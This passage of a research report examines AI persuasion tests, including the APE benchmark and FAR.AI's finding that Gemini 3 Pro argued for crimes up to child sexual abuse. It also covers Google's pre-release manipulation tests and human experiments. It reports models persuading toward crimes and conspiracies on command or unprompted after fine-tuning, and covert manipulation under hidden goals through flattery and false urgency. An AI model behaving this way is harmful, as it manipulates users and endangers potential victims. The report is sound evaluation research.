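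Both reproductions reused the original statements and instructions, so any flaw in APE's design would carry over. The reproductions are good evidence that the results are stable and don't come from a bug in the original code, but they can't show that APE measures the right thing.

### Objections to the design

APE orders the model to persuade, so it largely measures obedience, which is what matters when a user wants to misuse a model. It would be more worrying if the results depended on the exact wording of the order, particularly the claim that the conversation is research, which might make the request seem harmless. Kowal and colleagues replaced that claim with five other roles, including an online debater, a chatbot on a peer-support forum and a political strategist. GPT-4o's attempt rates changed somewhat and Llama 3.1 8B's hardly at all. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade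 on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI removed both the research claim and the plea to argue for dear life, and Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of harmful topics.

A language model also plays the person being persuaded, and language models are unreliable stand-ins for human beliefs. This would be a serious problem if APE measured whether the simulated person changed their mind. It matters less for the tested model's first reply, because the simulated person has sent only one message by then. The choice of simulator still matters a little. GPT-4o refused 28% of harmful requests when another copy of GPT-4o played the doubter and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A real target might also be lonely, angry or already half convinced. APE's main experiments include none of these people, since every simulated person starts out sceptical.

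Another objection is that APE doesn't distinguish a model that argues badly for a crime from one that argues well, though the first is presumably less dangerous. But on tests that score success, a model can score low because it is unwilling to persuade rather than unable. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models. In one of them, the model had to convince a simulated reader of a false fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly, mainly because in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the falsehood instead of defending it. When it did defend the falsehood, it was one of the most persuasive, succeeding 91% of the time against a median of 63% across the models.

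A jailbreak or further training could remove that unwillingness and leave the skill intact. Developers therefore need to know both how often a model tries to persuade and how effective its attempts are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports the two separately, using experiments with human participants. For the crimes in APE, testing the model's effectiveness on people would be unethical, so researchers can measure only how often it tries.

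### Persuasion that nobody asked for

APE's main test orders the model to persuade, so it doesn't show whether a model would push a user towards harm on its own initiative. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) removed that order, kept the statements and the doubtful user, and tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The model never argued for the plainly harmful statements, but without being asked to take a side, it argued for about 23% of the conspiracy theories and 25% of the statements about undermining control.

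The researchers then fine-tuned the model on roughly 1,000 truthful arguments about harmless topics, as a company might do to build a sales or campaigning assistant. Unprompted attempts to persuade on conspiracy theories rose to 59%, and attempts on plainly harmful statements rose from none to 4%. The first increase is far too large to be chance, but the second comes from four statements out of 100 and could be chance. Chang and colleagues tested only one small model and one set of persuasive arguments, and they did not check the grader against human labels in this new setting.

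Even so, the result suggests that customers who fine-tune a model need to run the test too. A developer might find no unprompted persuasion in its own model, but that finding wouldn't cover a version that a customer later fine-tuned to sell insurance.

Covert influence is even harder to test, because the grader has to recognise a hidden aim. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 conversations with each of 13 models. Each model received a hidden objective and advised a simulated user for four turns on matters such as shopping, life plans or emotional troubles. A grader that could read the model's written reasoning as well as its replies scored 15 manipulative tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and encouraging dependence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest scores. GPT-5.4 was about as capable in general but scored lower, so manipulation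 doesn't simply rise with ability.

Two of the tactics, flatly denying facts and doubling down on a falsehood, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations. Subtler ones, such as being deliberately vague or reframing the user's point of view, were common. A test for blatant lies alone would have missed most of what Yue and colleagues found. CogManip's scenarios involve everyday advice rather than crime or abuse, and APE covers serious crimes but only open persuasion, so neither tests whether a model would slowly and covertly lead a user towards a serious crime.

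### After the model agrees

Refusal rates also don't measure how a model behaves once it has accepted a task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, gave eight models 472 unethical persuasion tasks, including scams and misinformation, in conversations of up to 15 turns. People checked whether each model had refused, and a grader model then looked for 15 unethical tactics in the conversations that went ahead. The researchers checked the grader's judgements and found them 92.6% accurate.

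Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most tasks but used unethical tactics heavily in those it accepted. The comparison between models is slightly unfair, because each model's tactics come only from the tasks it agreed to do and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the grader. Still, a model with a low attempt rate may not be restrained in the attempts it does make.

Liu and colleagues also varied what information the persuading model had about its target. When that information included traits such as anxiety or fear of conflict, models adapted their tactics to them, even when the goal was ethically neutral. APE gives the model no such information. A criminal who had studied a victim could supply it, so APE may understate how manipulative a model's arguments would be in that situation.

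### Whether one persuasion test predicts another

The evidence suggests that a developer cannot treat one persuasion test as a guide to the rest. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in simulated settings that included bargaining, a debate, a sales conversation and a committee vote, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated others. Across the first five settings, the average rank correlation between settings was 0.055, where 1 would mean that two settings produced the same order and 0 would mean that one order was no guide to the other. The most manipulative model in the debate was the least manipulative in the sales conversation.

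With only six models, each of these correlations is very imprecise, and their average is not conclusive on its own. Dementaviciute and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using more models and tests designed by other researchers. Their average correlation was 0.25 across the eight tests that gave consistent results. The average was zero among the five models they accessed through APIs, which included the most capable ones.

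Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero persuasion, and the average correlation rose to 0.34 when they left refusals out. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of open, rational argument, but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. It refused to play one of those three, a game in which the model must trick its partner into saying a secret word. A regulator who saw only one of these two sets of scores might wrongly conclude that the model was a poor persuader or that it would manipulate people if asked.

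Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that testers choose several tasks that match the risk and report refusals separately, including indirect ones such as correcting a claim instead of defending it. APE already does much of this by separating attempts, refusals and replies that are neither. The choice of tasks is the bigger problem for crime and child abuse. The nine tests in the comparison include persuading someone to eat less meat, rewriting a text to make it more convincing and, closest to a crime, playing a con artist who asks for donations. None involves violence or the abuse of children, so a developer could run all nine before release and still not know whether its model would argue for either.

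## Gemini 3 Pro: what tests found before release and after

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published results from its own manipulation tests the same month. It had found nothing that called for holding the model back. Three months later, FAR.AI reported that it had run APE on the public model and found that the model would argue for nearly every crime in APE, including the sexual abuse of children. Comparing the two sets of results helps show whether Google's tests missed the problem, or Google found signs of it and still released the model.

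### What Google tested before release

The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for its most dangerous models, defines critical capability levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without added protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. Google also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that are getting close to the level.

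Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two tests for manipulation. One measured the model's propensity to manipulate. Gemini 3 Pro talked to a chatbot playing a user who had to make a decision. In the control condition, Google told Gemini only to help the user decide. In the adversarial condition, Google told it to win the user over to a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques as optional tools. Google then measured how often manipulative cues appeared in these conversations and in logs from an experiment on people. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro produced them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both conditions. Google doesn't give the rates, so the size of the increase is unclear.

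The experiment on people measured how well the model persuades. Google recruited 610 participants in Britain through Prolific, an online research platform. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Participants rated their opinions before and after, and Google recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition. Both Gemini models beat the flashcards on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Google concluded, mainly from this experiment, that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation level or come near the alert threshold. It gave the experiment the most weight because the level concerns how effective a model is.

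Google also brought in outside testers, whom it doesn't name. They sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation, extremism and harm to democracy, with an emphasis on malicious use. Using a classifier that they had built and subject experts had checked, they found a low rate of overtly harmful replies, but Google again gives no figure. They tested what Google DeepMind calls a "similar earlier version" of the model.

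Google DeepMind assessed child safety separately. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that specialist red teams tested the model and that it met the thresholds required for launch, but doesn't include the thresholds or the scores. The model also appears to have improved by 10.4 percentage points over Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's automated test of text safety.

### What FAR.AI found after release

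FAR.AI published APE results for three newer models on 10 February 2026 in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. APE measures how often a model tries to persuade a doubtful simulated person when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful statements. They also refused 15% to 20% of the statements on conspiracies and on undermining human control, which the companies' earlier models had almost never refused.

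Gemini 3 Pro argued for nearly all the plainly harmful statements, which covered mass murder, physical violence, torture, human trafficking and child sexual abuse. FAR.AI reports a rate of 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same topics. Of the twelve models in the 2025 study, only two small, older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, had complied more often. FAR.AI used no jailbreak. A plainer prompt, without the research claim and the dramatic plea, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%. If that run used all 100 harmful statements, the 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 82%, so the wording made some difference but most of the compliance remained.

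Reasoning effort made a much bigger difference. This setting controls how much a model reasons in writing before it answers. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade in about 90% of cases at low effort and about 25% at high effort. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either setting. FAR.AI doesn't explain the difference, but a model that reasons for longer may have more chance to notice what it would be persuading people to do.

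FAR.AI's headline result that Gemini got worse comes from the low-effort setting. There is no good evidence of a decline at high effort, because with 100 statements per run, the gap between 25% for the new model at high effort and 35% for the old one is small enough to be chance. But someone who wanted to send persuasive messages to thousands of strangers would have a reason to choose low effort, which is faster and cheaper.

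The near-zero scores for the other two companies show that a developer can train a capable model to refuse these requests. But the improvement may be less general than the scores suggest. Anyone can download APE, and a company that trained on its statements, or on close imitations of them, would score well without necessarily refusing other forms of incitement. Nothing suggests that either company did this, but a test with unpublished statements would settle the question.

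### Why the results differ

| Test | Version of Gemini 3 Pro | What the testers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, simulated users | Several, before release | Manipulative cues | More than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Google, 610 people | Several, including the final one | Changes in belief and behaviour | No significant rise over Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Outside testers, about 75,000 prompts | Similar earlier version | Overtly harmful replies | "Low" |
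| Google, child-safety red teaming | Not stated | Unpublished launch thresholds | Passed |
| FAR.AI, APE | Public version | Any attempt to argue for a serious crime | About 90% at low effort, 25% at high |

The two sets of results partly agree. Google's simulated conversations also showed more manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro than by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and FAR.AI describes its findings as consistent with that. It is harder to explain how a model that would argue for almost any crime produced few overtly harmful replies to 75,000 prompts and passed a child-safety gate.

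The prompts may have been different. Google mentions extremism and harm to democracy as subjects of the outside test, but not torture, trafficking or the abuse of children, and it doesn't say how many prompts asked for persuasion. If few did, even frequent failures on them would barely raise the overall rate. The child-safety tests could have had the same gap if they concentrated on sexual content about minors and on requests for direct help. Google's text-safety score seems to have improved while the APE score at low effort got much worse, as one would expect if Google's usual tests contained few requests to persuade. The difference in prompts is probably a large part of the explanation, but Google would have to publish its prompts, or at least its results by category, to confirm it.

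The tests also counted different things as harmful. FAR.AI counts any attempt to argue for the act. The outside testers counted overtly harmful replies, but a classifier could miss a calm, sympathetic argument for abuse that contains no threats, insults or instructions. Google's test looked for manipulative techniques, so it measured how a model argues more than what it argues for. A model could make an honest-sounding case for violence without using any of these techniques, or use several of them to promote something harmless.

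FAR.AI's grader could also be wrong, since it agreed with people only moderately well on harmful topics in 2025. However, it would have to be wrong about most of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to explain a rate of 90%. The replies FAR.AI published are also unmistakable attempts to persuade.

Another possibility is that the testers used different versions or settings. Google said it could rely on the earlier version because the final one showed no material change in capability. But a model can become more willing to argue for crime without becoming more capable, so that check suits a test of hacking skill better than a test of persuasion. FAR.AI's results also show that changing only the reasoning effort can move the attempt rate by 65 points, and Google doesn't say what setting the outside testers used. It is also slightly unclear which version FAR.AI tested, because its label, "09-18", is two months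 before the date on Google's model card. This may just be a slip for "11-18". Only someone with access to the earlier version could run APE on it and find out how much the version mattered.

The rise in manipulative cues didn't stop the release because, under Google's published rules, the manipulation level is a capability threshold, and Google judged it mainly by the experiment on people. A model that tried to manipulate everyone but succeeded no more often than its predecessor would be no closer to the threshold. Under the three conditions for catching a harmful behaviour, Google ran a test and the test showed that the behaviour had worsened, but this had no visible effect on the release. Google said only that it would keep monitoring the behaviour, refine its tests and explore further mitigations.

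The capability threshold can't be the whole explanation, because Google also has content policies that prohibit material related to child sexual exploitation and content that encourages violence against people. Many of the arguments that FAR.AI collected would presumably break those policies whether or not they were persuasive, so ordinary content safety tests should have caught them. Either those tests didn't include requests for such arguments, or they used a version or setting in which the model refused, or the graders let the replies pass. The published results don't show which. Google could largely answer the question by releasing the failure rate for prompts that asked for persuasion, along with the reasoning setting used.

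Google could also have run APE itself. The test was public by the summer of 2025, and FAR.AI had told Google how earlier models performed on it. Google's account of its manipulation tests for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't mention APE.

### Whether the model was also more persuasive

Google reported no significant difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in its experiment on people. FAR.AI points out that the estimates for Gemini 3 Pro were markedly higher on both measures of belief change, and that the odds of a "sentiment flip" had more than doubled. It also argues that the new model was most likely more persuasive as well as more willing, and that Google had too few participants to establish this.

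Google's group sizes support the complaint about statistical power. The report gives 421 people in the adversarial condition and 189 in the control condition. These add up to 610, so the two models probably shared the 421, with about 210 people each. Suppose 10% of people flipped after talking to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Doubling the odds would raise this to about 18%, and an experiment with 210 people per model would detect the difference only about two times in three. A reliable test, with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, would need about 280 people per model, or more than 500 if only 5% flipped with Gemini 2.5 Pro. FAR.AI notes that some of the error bars span almost the whole chart, which suggests that Google's experiment had less power than in my 10% example.

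A result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the two models were equally persuasive. If the best estimate were a doubling of the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from half to eight times, someone with no other information should put the chance that Gemini 3 Pro was the more persuasive model at about 84%. FAR.AI's inference is a reasonable bet on the direction of the change, but it gives little information about its size. The two belief measures also come from the same participants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate experiments would be. FAR.AI doesn't discuss the results for donations and petitions.

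Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives 3.6 as the highest odds ratio for belief change, compared with a baseline that used no AI, for both Gemini 3 Pro and its successor. If 20% of the baseline group changed their belief, that ratio would mean about 47% of those who talked to the chatbot did. Google places this large effect below the alert threshold. Google measured opinions, donations and petitions, so these results don't show that the model could talk someone into a crime.

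### Large swings from one version to the next

Google changed the model behind the Gemini 2.5 Pro name several times during 2025. FAR.AI ran APE on successive versions, from the first preview in March 2025 to Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the attempt rate on harmful topics rose and fell sharply with no overall trend. Some versions are no longer available, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

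Model size did not predict safety either. In the 2-series, the smaller Flash versions were less safe than the Pro versions, but Gemini 3 Flash had a markedly lower attempt rate than Gemini 3 Pro.

A fix to one model can also be lost in the next. Google did not build Gemini 3 Pro by modifying an earlier model, so the improvement that FAR.AI reported in Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would not have carried over automatically. Google would have had to train the new model to refuse these requests too. Without a test for persuasion to crime, nobody would notice if that training fell short.

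These swings make a single test a poor guide to later versions. Suppose, for illustration, that each new version had an independent one in four chance of a high attempt rate, and that a developer tested only the first of five. The chance that at least one of the other four had a high attempt rate would be 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68%. Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation during development, which is better than testing once, but testing after the first release is the weak point.

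Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the gain could undermine the case that the model is safe. Google decides this using factors such as the model's size, its origins and its scores on general benchmarks. Further post-training could weaken a model's refusals without changing any of these. Google may catch such a change in its ordinary safety tests, but the framework wouldn't require a new manipulation test.

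Google DeepMind also releases new models often. Its *Model cards* page lists eight other general-purpose Gemini models between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, not counting image and audio models. Gemini 4 Carbon became available on 10 November, four weeks after Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). APE costs a few dollars a run, so it would be cheap to repeat for each new model.

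Safety reports have sometimes come out after the models they cover. Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, although the company said it had tested the model beforehand. Google later wrote in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that Google might then not publish separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

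### Google's response and later models

Google doesn't seem to have replied publicly to FAR.AI's February results. In a post on 26 March, Google DeepMind (2026) said its manipulation research is the foundation for how it tests its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and called testing an ongoing process. The post referred readers to the November 2025 safety report.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro nine days after FAR.AI published its findings. The new model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, so it may argue for crime as Gemini 3 Pro did. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.1 Pro met the child-safety launch thresholds and stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation. The model card reports the odds ratio of 3.6 but not how often the model attempts manipulation.

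Google ran the manipulation evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which gives the model more room to reason. That makes sense for finding the upper limit of a capability, but it could be the wrong choice for measuring propensity, since Gemini 3 Pro was far less willing to argue for crimes when it reasoned more. A developer that wants to find the worst behaviour also has to test low reasoning settings.

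Google revised its framework in April 2026, but the manipulation level remained "exploratory" and kept essentially the same definition. The revision added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for significant risks that appear before a model reaches a critical level. Google set tracked levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the risk that a model escapes human control, but not for manipulation. If a model reaches neither a tracked nor a critical level, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable under the framework. A high attempt rate alone would therefore still not block a release under the framework, though another Google policy could.

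Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is much longer than the Gemini 3 Pro report and spends about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, including a section on independent outside testing. A separate chapter covers safeguards against misuse, but its sections on how well they cover harmful requests are about hacking and weapons of mass destruction, not persuasion.

FAR.AI does not appear to have published APE scores for any Gemini model after Gemini 3 Flash. Its public leaderboard, launched in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, ranks models by how much it costs to jailbreak them into helping with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. The March 2026 runs by Inspect Evals used older OpenAI and Anthropic models. The public evidence does not show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro or either Gemini 4 model would argue for the abuse of a child.

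## Experiments on whether AI persuasion works on people

A model that always argues for a crime would do little harm if it never convinced anyone. Researchers have measured how much AI arguments persuade people in experiments with tens of thousands of participants, but none of these experiments tested arguments for serious crime.

### How the experiments work

Researchers recruit paid volunteers online and ask them how strongly they agree with a claim, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a comparison group. Afterwards everyone rates the claim again. Because the assignment is random, researchers can attribute a difference between the groups' average changes in rating to the conversation. Some experiments also offer participants a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition or give away part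 of their payment.

The measured effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what the comparison group does. If that group chats with an AI about something neutral, the experiment measures the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. If it reads one-sided arguments instead, the experiment measures only what the chatbot adds beyond those arguments, so results from the two designs are not directly comparable.

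### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* in March 2026, four months after it released Gemini 3 Pro, the model used in the experiments. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investment and health supplements.

About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. Gemini had a hidden goal in both versions, with instructions to use manipulative tactics in one and not to deceive in the other. The table gives the share of people who started on the other side and crossed the midpoint of the scale.

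| Subject | Cards | Gemini, told to manipulate | Gemini, given only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 62% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 55% | 41% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. On public policy, the odds of switching sides were about 0.96 with the manipulative chatbot and 0.46 with the cards, a ratio of 2.1. The ratio was 3.4 for investment and 1.4 for health.

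Gemini had less effect on what people did with their money. With the manipulative version, 62% of participants staked a bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The share who donated to a political cause rose from 12% to 15%, and the share who bought a supplement rose from 10% to 11%. Either of the last two increases could be due to chance.

A grader model checked the public policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the goal, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they persuaded. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging another group correlated with more. These correlations don't establish which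 tactics work, because a chatbot may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting. The grader's mistakes may also have weakened the correlations. The grader was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a deliberately difficult set.

A developer therefore can't use a count of manipulative tactics to predict how many people a model will convince. Simulated conversations may also give the wrong count. When a language model played the participant, the share of replies with a manipulative tactic rose from 30.3% to 64.5%, although the researchers could also let Gemini behave more aggressively when no real person was present.

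Gemini's success on one subject did not predict its success on another. It had a large advantage over the cards on investment and little or none on health, partly because the health cards, which looked like customer reviews, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries. Results that don't carry over from investments to vitamins are a poor basis for predicting whether a model could persuade people to commit violence.

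King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google tests terrorism and child safety separately and that this research doesn't cover them.

### Political opinions, petitions and donations

The largest experiments concern politics. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute and others in which more than 42,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Participants' opinions moved by about 10 points on average. Conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a fixed message, and models that used more facts were more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference.

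Effects are smaller when people already have a firm view. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI systems moved opinions on British policy by about 13 points, champion debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

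The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was only as persuasive as the debaters. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

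Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The fading matters less for crime than for elections, because a crime committed on the day of the conversation does harm even if the person soon regrets it.

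A change of opinion is also a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 14,779 British adults were asked to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but the ranking of strategies supports the same conclusion, since supplying facts about the issue was among the best of the eight at changing opinions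 and the worst at getting signatures.

Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who did.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories

Promoting a conspiracy theory is closer to harmful persuasion, because the AI has to argue for something that is usually false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. Kowal and Timm, who led the work on APE, also worked on this study.

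A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. Ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. Telling it to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to about 4.6 points, partly because it then sometimes argued against the theory.

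The last experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards in place and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. The researchers judged whether a model had complied by running APE's grader on its first substantive reply.

| Model told to promote the theory | Complied | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points |
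| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and people ended up believing the theory less. So a low attempt rate does predict that a model won't spread a belief among real people, but the attempt rate is less useful for predicting how persuasive a model will be when it complies. The other three models all complied in most conversations, but Claude raised belief by about seven points more than Gemini, even though it made far fewer false claims.

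Nobody knows how long these false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them straight away, which a real manipulator would not do. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, participants in the first three experiments who had heard the case for a theory believed it less than they had at the start.

### Smaller effects outside the laboratory

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI persuasion is probably weaker in the real world than in experiments. The donations in the charity experiment, for example, were fractions of a pound, so the results may not apply to larger gifts. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and places current systems somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional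 persuader.

Part of the gap is attention. Researchers pay participants to read what the chatbot writes, but a stranger can ignore it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters whom one American campaign contacted by chatbot replied at all, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Suppose 15% of the people who replied had a full conversation and it moved them by 13 points, as in the laboratory. The average shift among everyone contacted would be

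0.017 × 0.15 × 13 ≈ 0.03 points

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, even including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. It concludes that the difficulty of reaching people at scale limits the threat for now.

Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterm elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is weak evidence, because many other things affect elections and advertisements differ from conversations.

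A field experiment gives better evidence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This had little effect on their views. The researchers had warned that everyday use may offer few opportunities to persuade.

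The field evidence is mixed. Linch describes a covert experiment in which Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts did better than about 98% of users, whereas OpenAI had rated the same model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile in its own test. The accounts also used false identities, which an ethical laboratory experiment would not normally allow. Forum users had asked for counterarguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention first.

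These results suggest that the laboratory figures overestimate how well AI persuades uninterested strangers, but not necessarily how well it persuades people who want the conversation. A user who returns every night to talk about a grievance against an employer is already giving the chatbot their attention.

### Why nobody can run the experiment on serious crime

If an experiment on persuasion to child abuse succeeded, a participant could harm a child. Only the adult participant could consent to the experiment. Even if the researchers stopped participants before they acted, the experiment would still have made someone more willing to abuse a child.

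Researchers also could not rely on correcting the participants afterwards. In the conspiracy experiments, the correction worked on average, but it may have failed for some participants. That might be tolerable if a few people still held false beliefs about the moon landing, but not if even one went home more inclined to hurt someone.

Researchers already stop well short of trying to persuade participants to commit crimes. Costello and colleagues asked participants for mock posts in favour of conspiracy theories rather than let them publish real ones. Google DeepMind used invented charities and supplements because it considered causing real harm in an experiment indefensible. King says the company is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically on deeply held personal beliefs, a much less dangerous subject than crime.

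Ethical experiments could get somewhat closer to measuring persuasion to crime, for instance by testing whether a chatbot can talk people into misreporting a dice roll to win an extra pound from the researchers. Even a large effect would be little evidence of whether a chatbot could persuade people to commit violence.

### What permitted topics imply about crime

Anyone who uses these experiments to estimate the danger of a model that argues for crime is relying on four premises:

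1. Conversations with AI change people's minds on permitted topics.
2. They also change what people do.
3. The effect carries over to acts that most people find abhorrent.
4. People who might commit such acts will have the conversation.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second premise holds for easy, legal actions such as signing a petition. A person who commits a serious crime risks prison, and none of these experiments involves a comparable risk.

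The third premise is the weakest. Most people have never thought hard about rail policy, so an unfamiliar fact may be enough to change their minds, but their objection to abusing a child doesn't come from a lack of facts. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure, so even their results don't show what happens when a chatbot argues with someone who is firmly convinced. People can still be persuaded of something they oppose. In Hackenburg and Wagner's experiments, 48% of those who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards, though disagreement over a policy is much milder than moral revulsion.

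However, the average person's resistance may not matter much. In the petition experiments, the AI mostly got signatures from people who already agreed. If crime works similarly, the people most at risk are those who already have a desire or grudge that a chatbot might help them excuse. The average result among ordinary volunteers would be of little use for judging their risk. Costello and colleagues also found that the effect varied widely between people and was larger among those who trusted AI more. Google DeepMind left for future research highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people, as well as companionship and mental health.

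How far the fourth premise holds depends on who starts the conversation. Most strangers will ignore a message, but a very low success rate can still matter if the sender contacts enough people. Suppose a chatbot contacted a million people and they responded like the voters in Tadepalli's example. About 17,000 would reply, and roughly 2,500 would have a long conversation. If the chatbot persuaded one of those 2,500 to commit a serious crime, that crime might not otherwise have happened.

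Even without the ethical problem, it would be hard to rule out a rate that low with an experiment. About 6,800 people talked to Gemini in Google DeepMind's nine studies. If nobody were persuaded in an experiment of that size on crime, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,300, according to the zero-failure formula.

The experiments on permitted topics therefore suggest that a persuasive model that will argue for a crime could plausibly influence some people who already lean towards it. There is little reason to think it would convert a typical person. The experiments don't estimate the effect on either group.

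### What experiments on people can add before a release

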